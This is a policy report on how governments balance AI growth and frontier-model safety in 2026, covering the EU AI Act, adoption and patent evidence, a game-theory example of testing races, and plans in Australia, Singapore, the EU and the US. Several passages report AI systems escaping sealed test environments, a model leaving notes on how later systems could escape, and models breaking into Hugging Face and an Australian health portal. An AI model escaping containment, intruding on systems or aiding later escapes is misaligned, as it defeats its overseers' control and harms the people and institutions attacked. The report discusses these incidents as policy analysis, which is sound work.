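Opponents of new rules argue the reverse, that regulation slows AI down. In *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*, written for the Montreal Economic Institute, Bentata and Bouzou urge Canada not to follow the EU's AI Act. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms and concluded that early rules in the EU and Britain delay product launches and access to frontier models. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) makes this case on behalf of DIGITALEUROPE,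 another industry association, in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

All three have a position to defend, but firms know their own costs, and which rules they object to matters more. Bonefeld-Dahl's complaint is about makers of machines and medical devices, which already have to comply with other product rules. A law that covered only frontier developers would not apply to those manufacturers. The small firms' complaint about late access to models is more relevant, since a testing law could delay a release.

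Adoption figures give little sign that the AI Act determines how many people use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Ireland had reached 49.9% on Microsoft's measure, as Goron reports. France stood at 49.6%, Sweden at 37.3%, Denmark at 32.4% and Finland at 30.6%, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. All five countries are subject to the AI Act. The United States, which has no comparable federal law, was at 31.3% a quarter earlier, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

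AI use grew faster in South Korea than in any other country, rising 3.5 points in three months to 40.6%, and the country had recently enacted a general AI law. Microsoft attributes an earlier surge there to government programmes, large improvements in models' Korean, and a craze for AI-generated cartoon images. The law was evidently not a major obstacle to growth, but these figures do not show whether growth would have been faster without it.

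A country's position in AI adoption rankings also depends on what is measured. Finland and Denmark rank low in Microsoft's comparison of individual AI use, but they were among the leaders when Cette and colleagues counted firms that use at least three kinds of AI. More than 20% of firms in both countries did so, compared with less than 10% in France. The same policy could therefore look successful or unsuccessful depending on the ranking. Cette and colleagues also found less adoption in countries with heavy "digital market regulation". This term refers to competition policy for digital markets, such as merger control, and does not cover model testing, so the finding is not evidence that testing requirements reduce adoption.

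*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), the most direct study on innovation, compares patent applications before and after three large packages of EU rules. Privacy patents grew more slowly in the EU than in the United States after the EU's data protection law took effect (23% against 47%). Among patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, a common sign of quality, growth was faster in the EU (71% against 44%). AI patents grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States around the time of the AI Act. Patent applications did not fall after any of the three packages.

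The result for AI is the weakest of these. It rests on a single later year, 2021, when the Act was still a proposal and not yet binding. A more demanding test compared the EU with a weighted mix of similar countries and found no statistically significant effect of the AI Act in either direction. The EU was also spending heavily on technology at the time, including €43 billion through its Chips Act, so the study cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the subsidies. The combination of rules and subsidies is still encouraging for a government that wants both growth and safety.

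Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explain far more. Their measure of regulation is an OECD index of rules that affect competition in ordinary product markets, so the 2% estimate is weak evidence of how frontier testing affects research spending.

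*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a study published by the International Monetary Fund, looked at share prices around the time the EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021. Firms that had a deeper presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns. The study interprets this as a sign that experience with EU rules helps a firm cope with new ones. The finding should reassure governments that fear investors will leave, but it also supports the worry that regulation favours established companies over newcomers.

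National investment totals are a poor way to judge whether growth policies conflict with risk duties. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), so a single data centre or funding round can reverse a country's apparent trend. Sector breakdowns also depend heavily on which countries are counted. The same paper reports that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% in the EU's 27 members. If investment jumps in the year after a government passes or refuses to pass a law, the assessor should first check whether a single deal caused the jump.

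### Whether restraint hands the lead to rivals

American technology companies rely mainly on a different argument against regulation, that it would let China get ahead. *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, turns this into an argument about safety. It lists dangers such as autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and calls American leadership the "sine qua non condition" for averting them. On this view, a delay for testing makes the world less safe because a less responsible country would set the rules.

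A Harvard economist gave the best reply in a column that Business Standard ran in August 2026. He argued that if China can eventually copy or steal each American breakthrough, no lead will last, and the two countries will just keep building more powerful systems. He also pointed out that governments can correct a rule that proves too strict but may be unable to undo the harm from a system that nobody can control.

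Others question whether there is a race. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, told Computer Weekly that the race has no finish line and that leaders who believe in it will make it real. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear to a 2017 Chinese government plan and reports evidence that the race narrative misreads China's priorities. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society also disputes the narrative in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

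These doubts may be justified, but they do not refute the argument, because two states can be tempted to skip tests even if neither believes in a final victory.

Suppose two developer states are each about to release a model. A state gains 10 if it releases without testing and 6 if it tests first. Each untested release also causes harm that reduces each state's gain by 3. If both skip testing, each gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If only one skips testing, it gets 10 − 3 = 7, and the other gets 6 − 3 = 3.

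| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| A skips | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by skipping whether B tests (7 rather than 6) or skips (4 rather than 3). B is in the same position, so both skip and get 4, although each would have had 6 if both had tested. Skipping brings a state 4 more in gains and only 3 in harm, because the other 3 of the harm falls on its rival.

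Supporters of the race argument are right that, in this example, a state that tests alone does worse than its rival. This does not show that testing is a mistake, because both states would be better off with an agreement.

A promise alone would not be enough, however, because each state could still gain 1 by secretly breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of more than 2 removes the temptation, since the average penalty per violation then exceeds the gain of 1. Even without a formal penalty, the cheated state could respond by skipping its own tests in future, but only if it found out. The cheat would then have gained 1 once and would get 4 instead of 6 on every later release.

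The size of the harm also matters. If a state expected to lose more than 4 from its own untested release, it would test even without an agreement. Much of the disagreement between those who fear losing the lead and those who fear the models is about how large this loss would be.

### What a small or buyer state gains by signing

Critics often doubt that recent declarations can achieve much without the United States and China. If the countries that matter most stay out, a small country might reasonably conclude that signing would change nothing.

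Adding a buyer state to the invented example can test this. The state builds no frontier models but suffers the same harm of 3 from an untested release. If it signs an agreement to admit only tested models, it gets them later and loses 1 from the delay. If only one untested release is in question, signing leaves the state better off only if the chance of that release falls by more than about 33 percentage points, because 3 times the fall must exceed 1. If the chance falls from 90% to 50%, the state avoids 1.2 of harm on average and ends up 0.2 better off. If it falls only to 70%, the state avoids 0.6 and ends up 0.4 worse off.

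Few small countries could shift the odds that much alone. Suppose ten of them together could lower the chance by 40 points, or 4 points each. A country that considers only its own effect gains 0.12 and gives up 1, so it stays out. Yet if all ten sign, each is 0.2 better off than if none had. Countries can get around this by writing an agreement that takes effect only when enough states have joined, as the Council of Europe did with its treaty. If all ten have to sign before the rule applies to any of them, each signature determines whether the full 40-point reduction happens.

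The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives another reason to think that smaller states matter collectively. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent those countries have now, because it includes people who left long ago. The initiative also concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment. A shared market or testing institute would be a more modest way for these states to work together, and would not require any of them to build a frontier model.

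Most leaders who signed the Call for Control represent buyer states, and they seem to think they gave up little. Foreign companies would do most of the testing, and the buyer's own firms would carry on much as before. In Norway, Tellef Raabe and Aksel Sterri have argued that the country must test the models it is coming to depend on. Thaulow and Gulla agree but think this leaves Norway too passive.

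The main objection is that a buyer state can lose access to the models. Uppsala University (2026) argues that Europe was vulnerable while the United States blocked foreign users from Mythos, and reports that Washington lifted the block on 1 July. A delay for testing could also leave a state vulnerable, though less so, because attackers may not wait.

But the block applied to every foreign national, whatever their government had signed, so staying out of risk frameworks would have protected no one. A future American scheme might reward countries that avoid regulation, and a buyer state that signed would then lose access as well as the 1 it already loses to delay. In the example, an extra loss of 2 would mean that signing could never leave the state better off, since even a certain reduction in harm is worth only 3. The leaders behind the Call were aware of the issue. In the text published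 by the President of the Republic of Finland, they ask for stronger oversight without a wider gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result. Companies, not states, usually decide when to release a model, and a government may be unable to make them wait. The payoffs include no advantage for releasing first and no benefit from greater trust. A state that tests could lose customers to a faster rival, which would make skipping the tests more tempting. A buyer state that refuses to sign may still face the delay if developers hold back a model everywhere until they have tested it.

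The numbers are also based on the assumption that testing is harmless and completely effective. Evaluators can miss a danger, and a test can go wrong. Uppsala University reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. According to the column in Business Standard, one of the OpenAI models reportedly left notes on how later systems could escape more easily. If the numbers included harm from testing, a state would gain less from an agreement that required more tests without requiring them to be secure.

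## Growth plans combined with a signature: Australia, Singapore and the European Union

Australia, Singapore and the European Commission all signed the Call for Control in September 2026 while trying to attract AI investment. They differed most in their laws. The EU already required developers to test their most capable models. Australia's government had promised legislation but had no bill, and Singapore relied on voluntary testing by companies.

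### Australia's National AI Plan

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and gave the public four weeks to comment. Among other things, companies would have had to test their systems before release, monitor them afterwards and keep records that others could check. The proposal also covered general-purpose models, so it would have reached frontier developers.

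The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against the guardrails in August 2025. It preferred to rely on existing laws that apply to any technology because it feared new rules would discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and stopped work on the guardrails, as Johnson reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025).

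In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government called existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI risk and left each regulator in charge of its own field. It said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, but did not explain how it would decide that.

The growth measures were larger, though much of the money was not new. The *National AI Plan* (2025) listed more than A$460 million in existing funding for AI, most of it research grants. It promised another funding round to help businesses and researchers commercialise AI, and it offered investors help with approvals. Companies had already announced data centre projects that could grow to more than A$100 billion. The government named data sources for measuring success, such as the national statistics bureau and a tracker of AI adoption, but set no numerical targets. Assessors therefore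 cannot judge the plan by missed targets, as they can with Canada's.

Farida Akhtar, a finance lecturer at Macquarie University, defended the growth-first emphasis in expert reactions that Scimex published. She argued that it matched the targeted efficiency gains AI was likely to deliver. Her argument is plausible for automated investment advice, which she researches, but it has little bearing on a model that can break into a computer network.

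### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The plan's main new safety measure was the AI Safety Institute. In its response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) put the institute's funding at A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year. Funding over the first four years averages about A$7.5 million a year, so the government was planning for an institute of roughly constant size.

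The four programmes that make up the A$460 million add up to A$465.9 million, and the institute is not among them. Its A$29.8 million is 6.0% of the combined money, or 29.8 ÷ (465.9 + 29.8). The share falls to 2.0% if the total also includes the A$1 billion the government has committed to critical technologies, including AI. Canada's institute received 1.9% of the total for Canada's plan. The comparison is rough, because the sums cover different periods and some Australian research grants may pay for safety work.

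The institute's powers were limited. It was to test frontier models, advise ministers and regulators, and take part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts, but the Australian Government stated that the institute "will not be a regulator". If a developer refused to provide a model, the institute could tell a regulator, which could act only if the developer had broken an existing law.

Under the plan, Australia could join the network of institutes and share evidence, but it could not make developers test their models or report incidents. If Albanese had signed the Call with only this plan in place, he would have endorsed duties that his government had recently decided not to legislate.

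### What Australia has promised since July 2026

The government had begun to change its policy two months before he signed. On 15 July, Albanese announced that it would legislate national AI standards and set up an Office of AI in his own department to draft them. The standards he described mainly covered electricity and water for data centres and payment for writers and artists, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs an AI governance centre at the University of Sydney, was not surprised, and told the magazine that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot".

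A consultation in September added safety duties for companies that train large models in Australia. These companies would have to meet binding security rules and report certain incidents to federal authorities, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The duties would apparently not have applied to a company that trained its models abroad and only sold them in Australia, and the leading American developers do most of their training in the United States.

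The government closed that gap on paper on 10 November, seven weeks after Albanese signed the Call and disclosed the intrusion into the Medicare portal. It announced mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

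- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond when the rules change.

These duties cover most of what the Call's signatories asked of companies. The first duty goes further because it applies during development as well as before release. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

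None of this is law. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not said which companies count as frontier developers, how many hours or days "rapidly" means, or how much an evaluator may see. Piper Alderman notes that the government could define frontier developers by training compute, model capability or revenue. A revenue threshold would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model, and a capability threshold would require someone to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

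The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the OpenAI intrusion. One was to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would commit it if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a person intended the break-in, which is the difficulty with ordinary hacking laws. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

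A parliamentary committee added some details in late November. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee made 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. The committee wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the same requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. This would suit Australia as a buyer state, because it could rely on a British or American evaluation instead of sending its own staff to California. But Australia would then depend on how thorough the foreign institute was and how much it was willing to share.

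The committee also recommended barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of incident information it was required to hand over. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. The idea has some merit, since a company that fears a fine has a reason to describe an intrusion as vaguely as possible. But if the protection is too broad, a company could report an incident mainly to make prosecution harder. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not mention them in its November announcement.

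It is also unclear who will do the testing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people were in the plan. The institute's budget dates from when the government wanted an adviser, and the committee recommended increasing it. The institute would also have to compete for public money. The Australian Academy of Science has asked for A$200 million a year for research computing, about 27 times the institute's annual budget. In its *Submission* to the committee, the academy argued that Australia's brief loss of access to American frontier models in June showed the danger of relying on other countries.

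### Attracting the companies Australia wants to regulate

Albanese's government still wants frontier developers to invest. It hopes they will train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence", Information Age reports. The argument has some merit, because Australian inspectors have no right of entry abroad. The parliamentary committee also wants Australian agencies to have early access to models trained in the country.

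Investment could also make the government reluctant to use its powers. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese has said that trying to legislate for every possible risk would only create "the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether". So far he has promised investors quicker and clearer approvals for buildings and power, but not for the release of models. Approving a data centre quickly does not prevent anyone from testing the models that run in it. A conflict would arise if the government offered a developer a lighter evaluation of its models in return for building a data centre.

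Albanese has a diplomatic reason to keep his word too. Australia is seeking a seat on the UN Security Council for 2029 and 2030, and he has cited Australia's work on AI risks when campaigning for it, according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). He has also called for the United States and China to agree on an AI pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, as Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports. The vote is due in mid-2028, and other governments should be able to see by then whether parliament has passed the bill.

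### Singapore's strategy and its AI council

Singapore's AI strategy is opportunity-led. The government published its first national strategy in 2019 and its second in December 2023. *National AI Strategy 2.0* sets out 15 actions on industry, research, skills, computing and trust, and aims to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000. In his budget speech of February 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council, chaired by himself, to oversee national "missions" to spread AI in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare.

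The Australian Academy of Science puts the Singapore government's investment in public AI research at more than A$1.13 billion through 2030. Some of that research deals with making AI reliable, so not all of the money counts as spending on growth. For its AI safety institute, the government used a research centre that it had set up at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million.

Singapore has no general AI law. It has passed narrow ones, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, and otherwise publishes voluntary guidance and free testing software:

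- AI Verify, from 2022, lets a company check its own AI system against 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. The software runs technical tests and takes the company through a list of questions about its procedures. The result is a report for customers or managers, with no pass mark.
- Project Moonshot, from 2024, tests applications built on large language models. It combines standard sets of questions with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
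- The Global AI Assurance Pilot, from 2025, matched companies that were using AI with specialist testing firms, so that somebody other than the user did the testing.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has had more influence on research than the size of its AI industry would suggest. In April 2025 it hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from American and Chinese institutions and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work into three areas. The first is assessing risk, which includes measuring dangerous abilities and identifying misleading test results. The second is building systems that do what their designers intend. The third is finding ways to monitor systems after release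 and step in when they go wrong.

The participants looked for research that rivals could share without giving up an advantage. Two aircraft makers can exchange information about a crash and still compete for customers, and two AI developers could share a method for detecting that a model has left its test environment. This is a plausible basis for cooperation between American and Chinese scientists. Cooperation is harder on methods that also make models more useful, since a developer would prefer to keep those to itself.

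As a risk framework, the Consensus requires nothing of governments. Nobody promised money or agreed to test anything. It helps the Call indirectly, because governments cannot agree on capability thresholds or verify one another's promises until researchers find reliable ways to measure what a model can do.

### How far voluntary testing meets a call for mandatory testing

CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Wong gave cross-border risk as his reason for signing and spoke of finding "practical ways to build common ground". Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that practical work must back up international cooperation, and pointed to the safety institute's contribution to global standards. She found it encouraging that OpenAI had highlighted the institute in an article. Praise from a developer is weak evidence that the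 institute can hold developers to account, but it suggests that developers take its technical work seriously.

Singapore can meet many of the Call's requests to governments without a new law. It already helps develop common test methods, and it could offer its evaluators to neighbouring countries that have none. This would help fill a gap, because Singapore was the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia on the list that the President of the Republic of Finland published.

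Singapore's testing tools do less to meet the demand on companies. They mostly test applications. A bank can use Project Moonshot to find out whether its chatbot gives customers offensive or false answers. That reveals little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon or would try to escape from a test, and the bank usually has no access to the model's inner workings. The company also chooses the tests and may keep the results private.

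The larger problem with any voluntary scheme is that the developers with the worst results have the most reason to stay out. Suppose five developers each sell a model in a country, and one model is dangerous. If the other four developers volunteer for testing and pass, the public sees a perfect record although the danger is unchanged. A mandatory test would at least give evaluators a chance of catching the dangerous model.

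Singapore has a reasonable defence for not requiring tests by law. It is a small market of about six million people, and a developer might withhold a model rather than comply. Test methods are also immature, so a legal requirement written today could force companies to run tests that soon become useless. And Singapore may benefit from other countries' laws, because the model a developer tests in order to sell it in Europe is the same one it sells in Singapore. But that benefit depends on the Europeans enforcing their rules and sharing what they learn.

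The government could go further without a general AI act by buying only models that an independent evaluator had examined and attaching the same condition to grants under the missions. A developer could still refuse testing, but it would lose public contracts. This would achieve more than a voluntary tool but less than a legal duty on every frontier developer.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

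Of the three, only the EU has binding rules for frontier models. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act sets stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Finally, it must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

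The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it and, in serious cases, have it withdrawn from the market. The Act does not require a licence before release, so the Commission usually intervenes after a model is on the market.

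The Act requires less independent evaluation than the Call does. The accompanying code of practice fills part of the gap. Developers that sign the code agree to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless they cannot find anyone qualified or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. They also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

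The code would not have required a warning to Australia about the OpenAI intrusion there, because reports under it go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities in Europe. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The code's signatories accept duties during development for models they intend to sell in Europe, but a model that a company keeps for internal use may fall outside both the Act and the code. Australia's proposed controls at every stage would cover more, if parliament passes them as announced.

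### The AI Continent Action Plan

The Commission is also pursuing growth. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 set out to build computing infrastructure, open up data, train specialists, spread AI in industry and simplify the rules. The Commission wants to mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of it private, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

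Most of this is compatible with the AI Act, and the gigafactories would probably produce models subject to its strictest duties. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. European developers that used a gigafactory for a long training run would have to run the same tests and file the same incident reports as OpenAI. The Commission would be subsidising their computers and regulating the models trained on them, which is consistent as long as its officials are willing to stop a model that public money helped to build.

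Public budgets are a poor guide to how the EU balances AI growth and safety, because the AI Act makes developers pay for their own tests and the budget shows only the cost of supervising them. In 2025 the Commission tendered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, less than 0.05% of the sum it wants for gigafactories. That percentage makes the EU look less serious about safety than Canada or Australia. An assessor should calculate safety's share of AI spending only for governments that rely on public money to get models tested.

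### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The last aim of the action plan, simpler rules, led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which are AI systems for particular sensitive uses, whatever model they are built on. These duties require makers to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that a system meets the requirements before selling it.

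| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

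The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake naked images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The case for the delay rests mainly on missing standards. The Act's requirements are general, and companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards. Europe's standards bodies had not finished those standards, and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. A maker of medical devices would have had to guess what counted as adequate data or oversight, then perhaps redesign its product when the standard appeared. Small firms would have found that hardest to afford. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about duplicate rules for machines and medical devices is also part of the case for the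 delay.

Civil rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the change. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 will not have the protections that the EU had promised from August 2026. The delay can also have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell hiring tools that may never have to meet the requirements. Companies that prepared for the original date have already paid for compliance, while their slower rivals have not.

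The lack of finished standards justifies some delay, because a firm cannot comply reliably with a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But lawmakers could have required systems sold in the meantime to comply later, so the delay does not justify exempting them. The Commission originally proposed to start the duties when the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start before firms know how to meet them.

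The delay matters little for the Call for Control, because the EU kept its duties on frontier models and began to enforce them six days after the Omnibus took effect. The delay is harder to reconcile with the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI, because it slows the EU's preparations for that treaty. The postponed high-risk rules are the part of the AI Act that protects people when an AI system helps to decide whether they get a job, a loan or a place at a university.

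### What each has promised, enacted and funded

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Promised | Enacted | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mandatory security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports for frontier developers, with a new regulator; bill due in 2027 | No frontier AI law; existing laws on privacy, consumers and online safety apply | A$29.8 million over four years for the AI Safety Institute; more than A$460 million in existing AI programmes |
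| Singapore | National AI missions under a council that the prime minister chairs; practical work on common safety standards | No general AI law; narrow laws such as the ban on election deepfakes; testing tools are voluntary | More than A$1.13 billion for public AI research through 2030; S$50 million in 2022 for the centre that became its safety institute |
| European Union | €200 billion in mostly private AI investment, up to five gigafactories and simpler rules | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models, with fines since August 2026; high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | €20 billion sought for gigafactories; about €9 million in contracts for assessing model risks, while developers pay for their own tests |

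## The United States: controls at home and refusal of global rules

The United States signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. But most of the companies those texts concern are American, so US government decisions affect frontier AI more directly than anything the signatories can do. Although it had no general AI law, the US government in 2026 asked developers for early access to their strongest models, forced one company to withdraw two models and pressed another to limit a release.

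### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its national strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The plan calls itself a "roadmap to win the race" and has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security.

Most of the plan's growth measures remove obstacles. It calls for agencies to find and revise federal rules that hold back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI money. It also calls for faster permits for data centres and chip factories, more models that anyone can download, and help for American companies selling complete packages of chips, models and software to allies. The plan has no national target for adoption or jobs, so assessors cannot check its progress as they can with Canada's targets.

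The plan contains more about testing than its reputation suggests. It gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also recommends research into how models work internally and how people can keep control of them. The law firm Steptoe judged in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the security provisions were broad enough to affect the whole industry, not just defence contractors. But developers would take part in the evaluations by agreement, and the plan proposes no law requiring them to do so.

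America's AI Action Plan criticized the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and objected that Chinese companies were shaping technical standards. It called for American diplomats to use their influence in these bodies to support innovation and oppose China's positions, and did not propose leaving them. This approach is compatible with membership of the network of AI safety institutes and with most of the voluntary schemes.

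### The administration's case against global rules

The administration refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, before it published the plan. Vice President Vance made the economic part of its case at the summit, saying that too much regulation could kill an industry that was just taking off. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from smaller competitors.

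In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, took him to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy.

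US officials repeated this position in September 2026, after a summer of AI break-ins. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, but added that the country would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. France had called that meeting, arguing that AI was making expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

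The administration also argues that American leadership in AI is a safety measure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that attacks using AI came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Trump said after a summit in China that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026) reports both remarks in *Bessent*.

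Vance's suspicion of large companies is reasonable, and the head of Cohere shares it, but legislators could address it with a law that covers only the largest developers and spares their smaller rivals. The worry about Chinese influence is most justified for UN bodies, where China has a say, and least justified for the Call for Control, which China did not sign. Bessent's claim about the source of attacks does not fit the events of the summer, when American models broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal.

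Sovereignty is a weak reason to refuse a political declaration, since a declaration gives no foreign official power over an American company. Kratsios's warning about drift is harder to answer, because the signatories of the Call want to move from talks to common standards, and then perhaps to an institution that enables verification, so a government that opposes that outcome has a reason to object early.

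### Early access under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening section he again refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but he concedes that advanced AI raises new national security questions. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

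1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
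5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Participation is voluntary. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval of models.

The second step creates a capability threshold of the kind that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by early 2025. The American threshold should exist by now, but it covers only cyber capabilities, and because it is classified, other governments cannot compare their own thresholds with it. The order also puts an intelligence agency in charge of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which represents the United States in the institutes' network, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The standards agency helps design the process, but the order does not list it among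 the bodies that the NSA director must consult when designating a model.

The 30-day period depends on a planned release, so a developer that intends to keep a model for its own use might never hand it over. The model that entered the Australian health portal was internal. Developers can show the government such a model earlier, but the order contains no request that they do so.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner's October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing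 models with foreign governments.

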